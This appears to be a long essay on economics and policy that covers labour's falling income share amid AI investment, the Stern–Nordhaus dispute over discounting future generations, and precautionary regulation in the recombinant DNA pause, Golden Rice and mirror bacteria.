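Before the AI boom, Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) discussed whether American workers were living through a similar pause. US figures for the third quarter of 2026 resemble Allen's. Output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, while real hourly pay, including benefits, was only 0.7% higher, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Labour's share of output was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) gives a lower number because it reports pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, which covers the whole economy.

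The gap of 1.7 percentage points is wider than the yearly gap in Allen's worst period, but that gap lasted for decades and this figure covers only one year. Some of the gap may reflect price differences, because the Bureau adjusts pay for the prices of what consumers buy and output for the prices of what businesses produce. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947.

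These statistics don't identify a cause, and the timing suggests that AI explains little of the long decline. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reported that labour's share peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Most of the fall therefore came well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Economists disagree about how much of the fall is due to weaker bargaining power, automation or changes in how businesses record their income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). Schneider (2026), in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, reported that the Federal Reserve's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said in November that spending on AI data centres was raising demand and inflation, and placed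 AI's productivity gains "in the future".

Employers' own explanations suggest a larger effect on jobs. American employers announced 617,189 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026 and attributed 121,401 of them, about 20%, to AI, according to a Taiwanese news report by 方 (2026), *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均*. They had attributed 54,836 to AI in all of 2025. In October 2026 the number was only 1,265, the lowest of the year. A company may prefer to blame a new technology for its layoffs rather than admit to weak sales, so these figures are better evidence of what employers say than of what AI did. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, but also saw signs that AI was replacing some younger and less experienced workers.

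Allen's model gives a reason to doubt that wages would catch up this time. British wages recovered because capital couldn't easily replace labour, so workers became scarce relative to mills and machines as these multiplied. Adding capital raises labour's share of income when the elasticity of substitution between the two is below one, and lowers it when the elasticity is above one. If AI systems come to do most of what workers do, data centres will substitute for workers instead of requiring more of them, and further investment could keep reducing labour's share. In the early years, the national accounts would look much the same whether or not wages were going to catch up, with high profits, heavy investment and wages lagging behind output.

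## Discounting future generations: the dispute over the Stern Review

British workers in 1820 endured hardships that mostly benefited people born later. With climate change, people alive now get cheap energy from coal, oil and gas, and much of the damage will fall on people not yet born. In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern recommended immediate, deep cuts in emissions. He estimated that unchecked warming would do as much harm as losing 5% to 20% of world output every year, forever, and that preventing the worst of it would cost about 1%. William Nordhaus, who had built one of the first models linking the economy and the climate, preferred a carbon price that starts low and rises. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) attributed Stern's call for immediate cuts to a near-zero rate of pure time preference combined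 with a particular assumption about how wellbeing depends on consumption.

### Where the discount rate comes from

Suppose that consumption per person is c today and grows at a steady rate g, so that it reaches c·e^(gt) after t years. An extra pound does less for people as they get richer. Economists usually assume that the wellbeing it adds is proportional to c^(−η), where η is the curvature. If η is 1, a pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the consumption, and if η is 2 it is worth a quarter as much. After t years of growth, an extra pound therefore adds e^(−ηgt) times as much wellbeing as it would now. Pure time preference multiplies this by a further e^(−ρt). The product is e^(−(ρ + ηg)t), which is the same as discounting the pound at the constant rate

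r = ρ + ηg.

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, after the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, who derived it in 1928. It gives a very different discount rate with Stern's figures than with Nordhaus's.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Curvature (η) | 1 | 2 |
| Growth (g) | 1.3% | 2% |
| Social discount rate (r) | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Consumption per person in 100 years | 3.7 times today's | 7.4 times today's |
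| Value today of £1 million in 100 years | £247,000 | £4,100 |

Stern would pay 60 times as much as Nordhaus for the same benefit. Many forecasts show growth slowing over time, and *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives Nordhaus's long-term rate as 4.5%. At that rate, his £4,100 would rise to about £11,100.

Pure time preference accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, though people often describe the dispute as being about it. The rest comes from Nordhaus's higher values for growth and curvature. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's ρ and changed nothing else, the £1 million would still have been worth only £16,600.

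Climate damage complicates this, because models usually treat it as a share of output rather than a fixed sum. A richer world then loses more pounds, although each pound matters less. If damage grows in line with consumption, its discount rate is ρ + (η − 1)g, which is 0.1% for Stern and 3.5% for Nordhaus. Losing 1% of consumption in 100 years counts for 90% as much as losing 1% today on Stern's figures, and 3% as much on Nordhaus's. When η is 1, growth cancels out and only ρ reduces the weight of the distant future. Stern's conclusion therefore depended on his choices of both ρ and η. Raising ρ to 1.5% would have cut the 90% to 22%, and raising η to 2 would have cut it to 25%.

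The simple rule also assumes that growth is certain. If growth varies randomly from year to year with variance σ², the rate becomes r = ρ + ηg − ½η(η + 1)σ². The last term lowers the rate because a cautious society saves more in case the future turns out poorer than expected. Drupp and colleagues cite an estimate that the reduction averages about one percentage point across the world.

Uncertainty about the rate itself has a similar effect. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's low rate but thought economists should be much less sure which rate to use. Suppose that 1.4% and 5.5% are equally likely to be right. The expected value of the £1 million is then the average of £247,000 and £4,100, or about £125,000. A single rate of 2.1% gives the same value, well below the 3.45% average of the two rates. Over 200 years the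 equivalent rate falls to about 1.7%, because the value at 5.5% is by then close to zero and the average depends almost entirely on the value at 1.4%. Someone who gives Stern even a moderate chance of being right should therefore use a rate closer to Stern's than to Nordhaus's for benefits a century away.

### Should wellbeing count for less because it comes later?

Ramsey thought discounting later enjoyments was indefensible and showed a lack of imagination, though he also worked out what would follow from doing it. Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen defended Ramsey's view in a 1992 essay. Parfit compared time with distance, pointing out that nobody thinks a death matters 1% less for each mile it is from us. At Nordhaus's rate of 1.5% a year, one death today counts as much as about 1,800 deaths 500 years from now.

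Parfit and Cowen argued that the other reasons for discounting, such as uncertainty and rising wealth, are only correlated with time, so a government can account for them directly without also discounting wellbeing because it comes later. People can hold this position without wanting to maximize total happiness. Nordhaus associated Stern's low rate with British utilitarianism, but John Rawls, one of utilitarianism's best-known critics, also found no grounds for pure time preference.

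Stern's 0.1% discount rate represents the yearly chance that humanity becomes extinct and nobody is there to benefit, so it isn't strictly pure time preference. It implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. That estimate may be too high or too low, but Parfit and Cowen could accept the principle because it discounts for probability.

Another worry is that treating all generations equally would ask too much of the present one. In the simplest growth model, each pound of capital earns a fixed return r, and society saves the share of its income that makes total discounted wellbeing largest. By the Ramsey rule, consumption then grows at (r − ρ)/η. Capital has to grow just as fast, so the share of income to save is (r − ρ)/(ηr). With a 4% return and Stern's values for ρ and η, society should save 97.5% of its income. Most people would conclude that something is wrong, but the low ρ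 need not be the problem. Raising η to 3 lowers the share to 32.5%, because it gives more weight to the fact that the present generation is poorer. Parfit and Cowen thought that if a sacrifice is too great to demand, we should say so rather than pretend that later people's suffering matters less. Unlike a discount rate, a limit on sacrifice could excuse a generation from giving up half its income while still requiring it to take a cheap precaution that saves lives in 500 years.

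Stern once called partiality towards nearer generations the only ethical argument for a positive rate of pure time preference that had some force. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen develops this argument in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* (δ is another symbol for ρ). The usual objection to pure time preference is that a person's date of birth can't lower their moral status. Mogensen replies that he cares more about his wife than about other people without thinking that they have a lower moral status. Parents may similarly favour their children, favour their grandchildren a little less, and so on. If concern halved with each generation of 25 years, the discount rate would be about 2.8% a year.

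Parfit objected that such a rate would have to fall with time. He seems right about the distant future, since it is hard to see why anyone should care much more about their tenth generation of descendants than about their eleventh. He also argued that special ties make no difference when we are inflicting grave harm. Mogensen points out in reply that the reasons against diverting a runaway trolley onto one person to save five are much stronger if that person is your own child. The example is convincing about protecting your child, but it is weaker evidence that you may harm remote strangers for a modest gain.

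Mogensen also raises the problem that kinship links each of us to only some of the people alive at any time. A Londoner is no more closely related to a stranger in Lagos today than to one born there in 2126. He responds by asking what humanity as a whole owes to those who follow, since everyone in the next generation is the child of someone alive now. This approach suits decisions the world makes together, as it might on climate change, but it fits less well when governments set their own policies, as they mostly still do.

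Generations overlap, but the argument from kinship treats them as successive. *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), a Crooked Timber blog post, calculates the effect of a 3% discount rate when generations are 25 years apart. If people care about their lives as a whole, this rate gives the lifetime welfare of someone over 50 twice the weight of their children's and four times the weight of their grandchildren's, though all three may be alive today. At 1.5%, the grandparent still counts about twice as much as the grandchild. Few parents would accept being given more weight than their own children, even if they might accept their children being given more weight than strangers in the distant future.

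Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, shows that, under standard assumptions, a lower social discount rate gives more weight to the future but less to the elderly. Suppose people save for their own old age at a market rate of 4%, and the government respects those choices but discounts between generations at 2%. A pound that today's 30-year-old receives at 70 then counts for e^(−1.6), or 20p. A pound for someone who will be 30 in that same year counts for e^(−0.8), or 45p. The government therefore values a pound for the older person less than half as much as a pound for the younger one. It could avoid this by overriding people's choices about their own savings, but it would then have to explain why its judgement is better than theirs.

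Nordhaus relied mainly on observed behaviour. If capital earns 5.5% a year, £4,100 invested today will grow to £1 million in 100 years. Spending £247,000 on a climate project that delivers £1 million then would pass up the chance to leave the same people about £60 million. This is a powerful objection to an inefficient project if somebody will invest the money and pass the proceeds on to those people. Otherwise it has the same weakness as the Kaldor–Hicks test, because people in 2126 gain nothing from a fund that could have compensated them but was spent by earlier generations.

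It is also unclear which return to use. Drupp and colleagues report that between 1900 and 2016 the world average return after inflation was about 1.8% a year on government bonds and about 0.8% on short-term government bills. Riskier assets earned more, but part of that return is a reward for bearing risk. Even if everyone agreed on 5.5%, we could not work out ρ from market returns alone, because with growth of 2% the Ramsey rule gives 5.5% if ρ is 1.5% and η is 2, but also if ρ is 0.1% and η is 2.7.

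### Can every generation count equally if history never ends?

If there are infinitely many generations and all count equally, most totals are infinite, so we can no longer tell which history is better by adding up wellbeing. Economists have looked for other ways to rank infinite histories, but several well-known results limit which rankings are possible.

In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans found that a preference for earlier generations follows from some harmless-looking requirements that do not assume one. Each history must have a numerical score. Slightly changing everyone's wellbeing must change the score only slightly, and some changes to the first generation's wellbeing must affect it. If two histories begin with the same generation, removing it and moving every later generation one place earlier must not alter which history is better. With a strong enough form of separability, the score has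 to be a sum in which each generation's weight is a fixed fraction of the previous generation's.

In 1965, Peter Diamond required that generations be treated equally, so that swapping the wellbeing of any two leaves a history exactly as good as before. He also required the Pareto principle, on which a history is better if some generation is better off and none is worse off. No complete ranking satisfies both requirements and is also continuous, meaning that small changes to everyone have only small effects. Continuity has the least ethical content of the three, so it is the natural one to give up.

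In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that giving it up still doesn't allow a numerical score that satisfies both equal treatment and the Pareto principle, even if each generation can only be well off or badly off. Their proof labels each generation with a different fraction between 0 and 1, using every fraction once. For any number x between 0 and 1, let H(x) be the history in which exactly the generations with labels below x are well off. If one more generation becomes well off, the score must rise, by the Pareto principle. But it must stay below the score of H(y) for every y greater than x, because H(y) has infinitely many more well-off generations than H(x), and under equal treatment it doesn't matter which generation was added. Each x therefore has its own gap between the old score and the new one, and no two gaps overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, but there are more numbers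 between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such score can exist.

A ranking without scores is still possible. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete rankings satisfy both equal treatment and the Pareto principle, but later mathematicians showed that nobody can describe one explicitly. An incomplete ranking is more practical. We could rank one history above another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays there, and leave pairs that keep overtaking each other unranked.

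These results support Nordhaus less than they might seem to. A rate of 0.0001% would satisfy Koopmans's requirements as well as 1.5% would. The results also assume a future that is certain to be infinite. If there is a constant 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and wellbeing has some upper limit, expected total wellbeing is finite even though every generation that comes to exist counts equally. Stern can therefore treat generations equally and still have a usable sum.

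### What economists and philosophers recommend

Drupp and colleagues surveyed economists in 2014 to find out how widely they disagreed. They identified 627 potential experts from publications on discounting in leading journals and used responses from 197, of whom 185 gave figures. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers. They found only 46 with relevant publications. Of these, 29 replied, but only 15 gave figures and 11 recommended a discount rate.

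| Median answer | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Social discount rate (r) | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Curvature (η) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Weight on justice rather than market returns | 70% | 80% |
| Value today of £1 million in 100 years | £135,000 | £91,000 |

Both medians are much closer to Stern's 1.4% than to Nordhaus's 5.5%. Economists recommended rates from 0% to 10%, but 92% would have been comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%, and over three-quarters accepted 2%. They disagreed more about pure time preference. Zero was the most common answer, and 38% chose 0.1% or less, but a minority with high rates pulled the average up to 1.1%. An economist who looked only at market returns would typically recommend a rate two percentage points higher than one who looked only at justice.

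Most of the economists surveyed did not apply the simple Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues combined each respondent's figures for ρ, η and g, the median discount rate was 3%, one percentage point above the median recommendation. In their comments, respondents mentioned uncertainty, the growing scarcity of nature and the case for rates that decline over time. Those who raised any of these points recommended lower rates.

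Nesje and colleagues entered the philosophers' and economists' median values for ρ and η into an updated version of DICE, Nordhaus's climate-economy model. The philosophers' lower ρ increases the weight given to the future, but their higher η reduces it if future people are richer, so the two differences nearly cancel out. The model's optimal carbon price for 2020 was $219 a tonne with the philosophers' values and $227 with the economists', and warming in 2100 was about 1.4°C in both cases. This agreement on policy is partly a coincidence and could disappear if growth were much faster or slower.

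The result also depends on how the philosophers' answers are averaged. No philosopher held the median combination of 0.075% and 1.25. When Nesje and colleagues ran the model separately for each philosopher and took the median outcome, the carbon price fell to $112 and warming rose to 1.8°C. The philosophers' figures should be treated with particular caution because nearly half of those who replied refused to give any. Many were uncomfortable with reducing justice between generations to a few parameters, so those who gave figures may think more like economists than their colleagues.

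### When a technology changes growth or survival

Climate calculations typically assume growth per person of 1% to 2% a year. A transformative technology might raise growth well above that, which would raise the discount rate through the ηg term. With the economists' median values, growth of 1.8% gives a rate of 2.3%, and £1 million in 100 years is worth about £100,000 today. If growth averaged 4.1%, the rate would be 4.6% and the same sum would be worth about £10,000. People would then be 60 times as rich as today, so an extra pound would matter little to them and would be a poor reason to impose hardship on anyone now, even if ρ is zero.

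*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds to the DICE model an AI sector that raises productivity, automates work, uses a lot of energy and helps people adapt to a warmer climate. If AI has effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, the model projects economic growth of 4.1% in 2100. If AI turns out more like earlier information technology, growth settles at 2.1%, compared with 1.8% in 2100 without AI. With today's weak climate policies, the more powerful AI adds 0.8°C to warming by 2100, and the climate costs cancel about a quarter of its economic gains. With the best carbon price, they cancel only about 1%.

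That best price starts lower than it would without AI and ends higher, reaching $557 a tonne in 2100 instead of $356. Ye and colleagues explain the balance between the two kinds of spending mainly by their returns. When AI investment earns very high returns, it makes sense to put more money there first, much as Nordhaus argued about capital in general. Later, a much larger economy has more emissions to cut. They keep the discount rate constant, at the average from the economists' survey, to isolate AI's effects. When they vary their assumptions, the discount rate and the size of climate damage affect the best carbon price more than AI's emissions do.

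In this model, climate damage can make people poorer, but there are always people whose wellbeing is added to the sum. Extinction would end that sum, and the Ramsey rule can't value the loss. The rule compares small amounts of consumption, and it includes ηg because an extra pound adds little to a rich person's wellbeing, but being rich doesn't make dying any less bad. With growth of 4.1%, discounting at 4.6% would reduce the weight given to the lives of people 100 years from now by 99%. Only the ρ part of that rate could apply to their wellbeing as a whole, and at 0.5% it would reduce the weight by 39%.

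Valuing extinction also requires judging how good it is to be alive at all. The Ramsey rule does not require this judgement. Adding the same amount to everyone's wellbeing in every year would make extinction much worse, but it would leave r unchanged because an extra pound would still make the same difference. Curvature also matters here, because it affects how much risk of death people would accept in return for higher consumption.

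The rate of pure time preference, ρ, affects the weight given to extinction even more than the weight given to climate damage. Suppose that population and wellbeing stay at today's levels for as long as humanity survives. The discounted value of the whole future is then 1/ρ years of present wellbeing, which is 1,000 years at Stern's 0.1% and 67 years at Nordhaus's 1.5%. A 1% risk of immediate extinction is therefore as bad as losing ten years of everyone's wellbeing at Stern's rate, and eight months at Nordhaus's. The choice of ρ can also change the best date for launching a dangerous but useful technology.

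Stern's 0.1% is an estimate of yearly extinction risk. Treating that risk as fixed is reasonable in a study of climate policy if the policy hardly affects it, but a new technology might change it. If AI permanently doubled the yearly chance of extinction to 0.2%, the expected future would shrink from 1,000 years to 500. An analyst who left the rate at 0.1% would miss that loss. Raising the rate to 0.2% would only give future generations less weight, when the loss should be counted as a harm from the technology.

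## Precaution in biology: the recombinant DNA pause, Golden Rice and mirror life

Stern assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction in his calculation. The biologists who first joined genes from different species, in the early 1970s, had almost no data on the dangers of their experiments but still had to choose a pace. They stopped some of the work for seven months, then resumed it under rules that regulators later loosened. By contrast, regulators and courts have held up Golden Rice, a vitamin-enriched crop, for most of its history, and since 2024 scientists have urged one another not to build a mirror-image bacterium at all.

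### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a tumour-causing monkey virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg held off on putting the combined DNA into living *E. coli* after another scientist, Robert Pollack, warned that it might endanger laboratory workers. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had given *E. coli* a new gene for antibiotic resistance, using a method that many laboratories could copy.

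In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For other animal DNA, they asked only that scientists think carefully before using it. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

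The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported that most work should resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk. Minimal-risk experiments required lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while high-risk ones required airlocks and showers. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The safeguards would be strictest at the start and change as scientists learned more.

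The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) traces how the NIH relaxed them.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 1974 | Scientists defer two types of experiment |
| February 1975 | Asilomar participants agree to resume most work under containment |
| June 1976 | NIH issues guidelines that bind the research it funds |
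| January 1979 | Revised guidelines take effect and exempt many experiments |
| January 1980 | NIH lowers containment for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the host in about 80% of studies |
| July 1981 | NIH exempts research with K-12 |
| April 1982 | NIH simplifies the rules but keeps them mandatory for institutions it funds |

The feared hazards proved almost non-existent. K-12 is a laboratory strain that is unlikely to colonise the human bowel, and biologists found that DNA also moves between species in nature. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Experts on infection could have provided some of this reassurance sooner. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, regretted that the molecular biologists had not consulted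 these experts, who understood how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen.

Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, thought the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. But NIH had not included a procedure for revising them, and opponents of the research focused on whether it was following due process in changing and administering the rules. The rules barely changed for two and a half years, more than four times as long as the original pause. The delay probably did only modest harm to patients. Human insulin, the first medicine made with the technique, reached the American market in 1982, and until then people with diabetes could use insulin from pigs and cattle.

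Scientists everywhere observed the pause, although many of them objected to it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* attributes their later compliance with the guidelines to professional duty and to money, since NIH funded the vast majority of the work and could withdraw support. Scientists also wanted to avoid harsher rules from politicians. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, none of which passed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The pause was easier to accept because the 1974 letter called for a conference early the next year, so nobody was being asked to give up a career. Few companies yet had a stake, though Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, notes that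 Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the pause.

The voluntary agreements might not have lasted much longer on goodwill alone. Fredrickson recalled that they were already weakening by 1976. It is also unclear whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study of the episode as a precedent for AI safety, points out that the weakened bacteria proved hardier than their designers believed. Suppose a dangerous organism would escape about once a month and better procedures halve that rate. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the harm, but if it could destroy civilisation, they only delay the catastrophe by about a month.

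### What has the delay to Golden Rice cost?

Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in places where poor families live mainly on rice. In 2000 the plant scientists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced a rice that makes beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The first version contained little beta-carotene, but in 2005 researchers at the company Syngenta reported one with up to 23 times as much. The developers let farmers who earn less than $10,000 a year use it for free.

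The Philippines came closest to growing Golden Rice widely. According to the Philippine Court of Appeals, the state rice institute, PhilRice, applied in February 2017 to run field trials. Regulators permitted commercial planting in July 2021. Opponents then sought a writ of kalikasan, a Philippine legal remedy for environmental harm, and PhilRice announced that the court had revoked the permit in April 2024. In August 2024 the court modified its ruling but kept the ban on commercial planting, and PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin (2025).

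The country has not rejected all modified rice. ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology, reports in *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) that regulators approved another engineered rice, with extra iron and zinc, in April 2026. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that MASIPAG, a farmers' network, objected that biosafety safeguards were weak and that the crop could threaten biodiversity and farmers' livelihoods.

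The best-known estimate of the losses from delaying Golden Rice comes from the agricultural economists Wesseler and Zilberman. In 2016, defending a calculation they had published two years earlier, they concluded that misguided regulation of the crop had caused the loss of millions of healthy life-years and billions of dollars. Their original figure, for India alone, was 1,424,000 life-years since 2002, according to Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*. Life-years lost include both early death and years lived with disabilities such as blindness.

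Wesseler and Zilberman's model assumes that a government has reason to wait before approving something it can't easily undo, because it may learn more. The government should approve only when the expected benefits exceed the costs by some margin. India had not approved Golden Rice, so they calculated how large the costs must have seemed for the delay to make sense. The minimum was $199 million a year, which they took as a measure of the opposition's power. But this method would count officials' fears, activists' pressure and an unfinished crop all as perceived costs, so we can't infer from the figure who caused the delay.

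The weakest part of the health estimate is its start date of 2002, when the improved version did not yet exist. Breeders then had to cross the trait into local varieties without losing yield, and Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that breeders had still not managed this. If losses accrued evenly and farmers could have had a good variety only halfway through the period, faster approval would have prevented at most half the losses. Supporters reply that strict regulation also slowed the breeding by making every field trial expensive. Both explanations are probably partly right, but nobody can reliably say how much of the delay each accounts for.

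People would also have had to buy the rice. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) summarises a survey of 333 Filipino adults, whose willingness to eat the rice depended most on access to reliable information and confidence that shops would stock it. Vitamin capsules and more varied diets would have prevented some of the same deaths. SEARICE (2024), a group that campaigned against the crop, disputes the nutritional benefit and does not consider it worth the potential harm to the environment and farmers.

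Even if the Indian estimate is ten times too high, the delay lost about 142,000 healthy years of life. It is hard to name an environmental harm from beta-carotene in rice that would outweigh that, so the delay looks like a serious mistake.

### The call not to build mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from the American genomics institute JCVI, explains that all known life builds proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune defences and many antibiotics work by binding to molecules of a particular shape, and they might not bind to the reversed versions. The viruses that normally infect bacteria would probably be unable to infect a mirror bacterium. If it could find enough food, it might therefore spread through people,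 animals and plants with few of the usual checks.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this danger in *Science*. Several had previously hoped to create mirror bacteria, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The group recommended that, without compelling evidence of safety, nobody should create mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures" (quoted in Common Dreams). At Asilomar, the prospect of using weakened bacteria had helped persuade scientists to resume work. The 2024 group rejected that solution because a single escape might be impossible to reverse.

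Institutions have responded mostly with reviews and statements. In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Some of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist still pursuing the goal. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that Britain's public research funder, UKRI, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research with potential for misuse. It also quotes a biosecurity expert who was disappointed that major funders had not imposed an immediate moratorium. The US National Academies published the proceedings of a workshop, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the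 ability to make mirror life was growing, Science Focus reported.

Some biologists think the science does not yet justify the alarm. Ting Zhu runs a laboratory in China that makes mirror-image molecules. According to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an MIT Technology Review article, Zhu says mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science and considers a broad moratorium on early-stage research premature. AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, quotes a critic who wanted a deeper discussion of how the immune system and existing drugs might cope with mirror organisms. But the 2024 group included a leading immunologist, so it avoided at least part of the mistake that Fredrickson regretted.

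The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Zhu's objection concerns early research and the 2024 recommendation concerns whole organisms. Almost nobody wants to ban mirror proteins, which may make longer-lasting drugs. The difficult cases lie between proteins and organisms. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, could make such drugs cheaply, but it would also remove a major obstacle to building a mirror cell.

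### Weak and strong precaution

All three disputes involve the precautionary principle, which has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version appears in Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, when environmental damage could be serious or irreversible, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. This version does not require anyone to ban whatever is uncertain, and because the measures must be cost-effective, governments have to consider what would be lost by taking a precaution.

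The strong version of the precautionary principle forbids a possibly harmful activity until its supporters show that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, issued by a group of scientists and activists in 1998, comes close by placing the burden of proof on the activity's proponents. Philippine court rules also lean this way, because they give the right to a healthy environment the benefit of the doubt when the science is uncertain. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Philippines court bungled its interpretation of the precautionary principle* (2024) argues that the Golden Rice judges misapplied Principle 15. It is a partisan opinion piece on a website friendly to biotechnology, but the wording of the principle gives it some support. Principle 15 refers to "cost-effective measures", and a judge could not establish that a ban was cost-effective without counting the children who might go blind because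 of it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle defeats itself. It forbids planting Golden Rice, which might damage the environment, and also forbids withholding it, which might leave children blind. Governments avoid the contradiction only by ignoring one set of risks, usually those of the status quo. A defender could say that the principle covers only actions, not omissions. But a child who goes blind has little reason to care about that distinction, and revoking a planting permit is itself an action.

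A better reply is to restrict the principle to irreversible or catastrophic harm. Irreversibility alone is too broad, since almost any death is irreversible, as is the spread of a gene from one field to the next. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposes tighter conditions, adapted from Rawls. He argues that we should guard against the worst outcome when we have no reliable probabilities, would lose little we care about by being cautious, and could not accept some of the possible outcomes of the alternative. The threat must also be realistic, since otherwise the principle would apply to any imagined catastrophe.

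Mirror bacteria fit these conditions well, because people would give up little by not making them. Golden Rice does not, because holding it back means accepting preventable deaths. The 1974 pause also fits. Its danger proved imaginary, but a precaution can be sensible even if the harm never comes, just as fire insurance can be sensible for a house that never burns down. The case for the recombinant DNA rules weakened as evidence arrived, though, and by 1978 Gardiner's conditions no longer supported much of what NIH still required.

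Gardiner's version provides no guidance when delay could itself be catastrophic, which is one reason it cannot settle disputes about pausing AI. It also leaves open which threats are realistic. In 1974, for example, some very able scientists thought cancer-causing gut bacteria were a realistic threat.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with the timing of any such decision. Early in a technology's life, people can change its course easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing options that people can correct later, since better forecasting would not solve the problem.

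The Asilomar participants followed something like this advice when they started with strict rules and planned to adjust them. Berg thinks they succeeded partly because they acted before "an entrenched, intransigent and chronic opposition developed". He doubts that a similar conference could settle disputes over engineered crops or embryo research, where commercial interests and religious convictions are already involved. People who cite the dilemma often overlook that rules can become entrenched too, as happened with the frozen guidelines of 1976 to 1978, so a government that regulates early may find its own mistakes as hard to correct as an industry's.

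Mirror life is at the stage when a technology is easiest to steer, with no products, no industry and apparently nobody still trying to build it. Waiting for better knowledge before steering it would give up some of that advantage. Researchers can learn more without making a whole organism, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins. A later section works out the formal value of waiting, which depends on whether researchers can learn safely in the meantime.

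### What a quiet outcome can show

When people take precautions and no disaster follows, the precautions may have worked or may have been unnecessary. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a feared hazard is real, that a real hazard would certainly cause a disaster without precautions, and that precautions would prevent the disaster 90% of the time. If no disaster happens, the chance that the hazard was real falls only from 10% to about 9%, so we have learned almost nothing about whether the precautions were needed.

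Relaxing the rules on recombinant DNA provided much better evidence about the risks. Once NIH had exempted experiments with the K-12 strain of E. coli, the federal guidelines could no longer explain why those experiments caused no harm, so the absence of harm became strong evidence that they were safe. It was much weaker evidence about the experiments that were still controlled. Nobody can loosen a ban on mirror bacteria in the same way if the first escape might be catastrophic.

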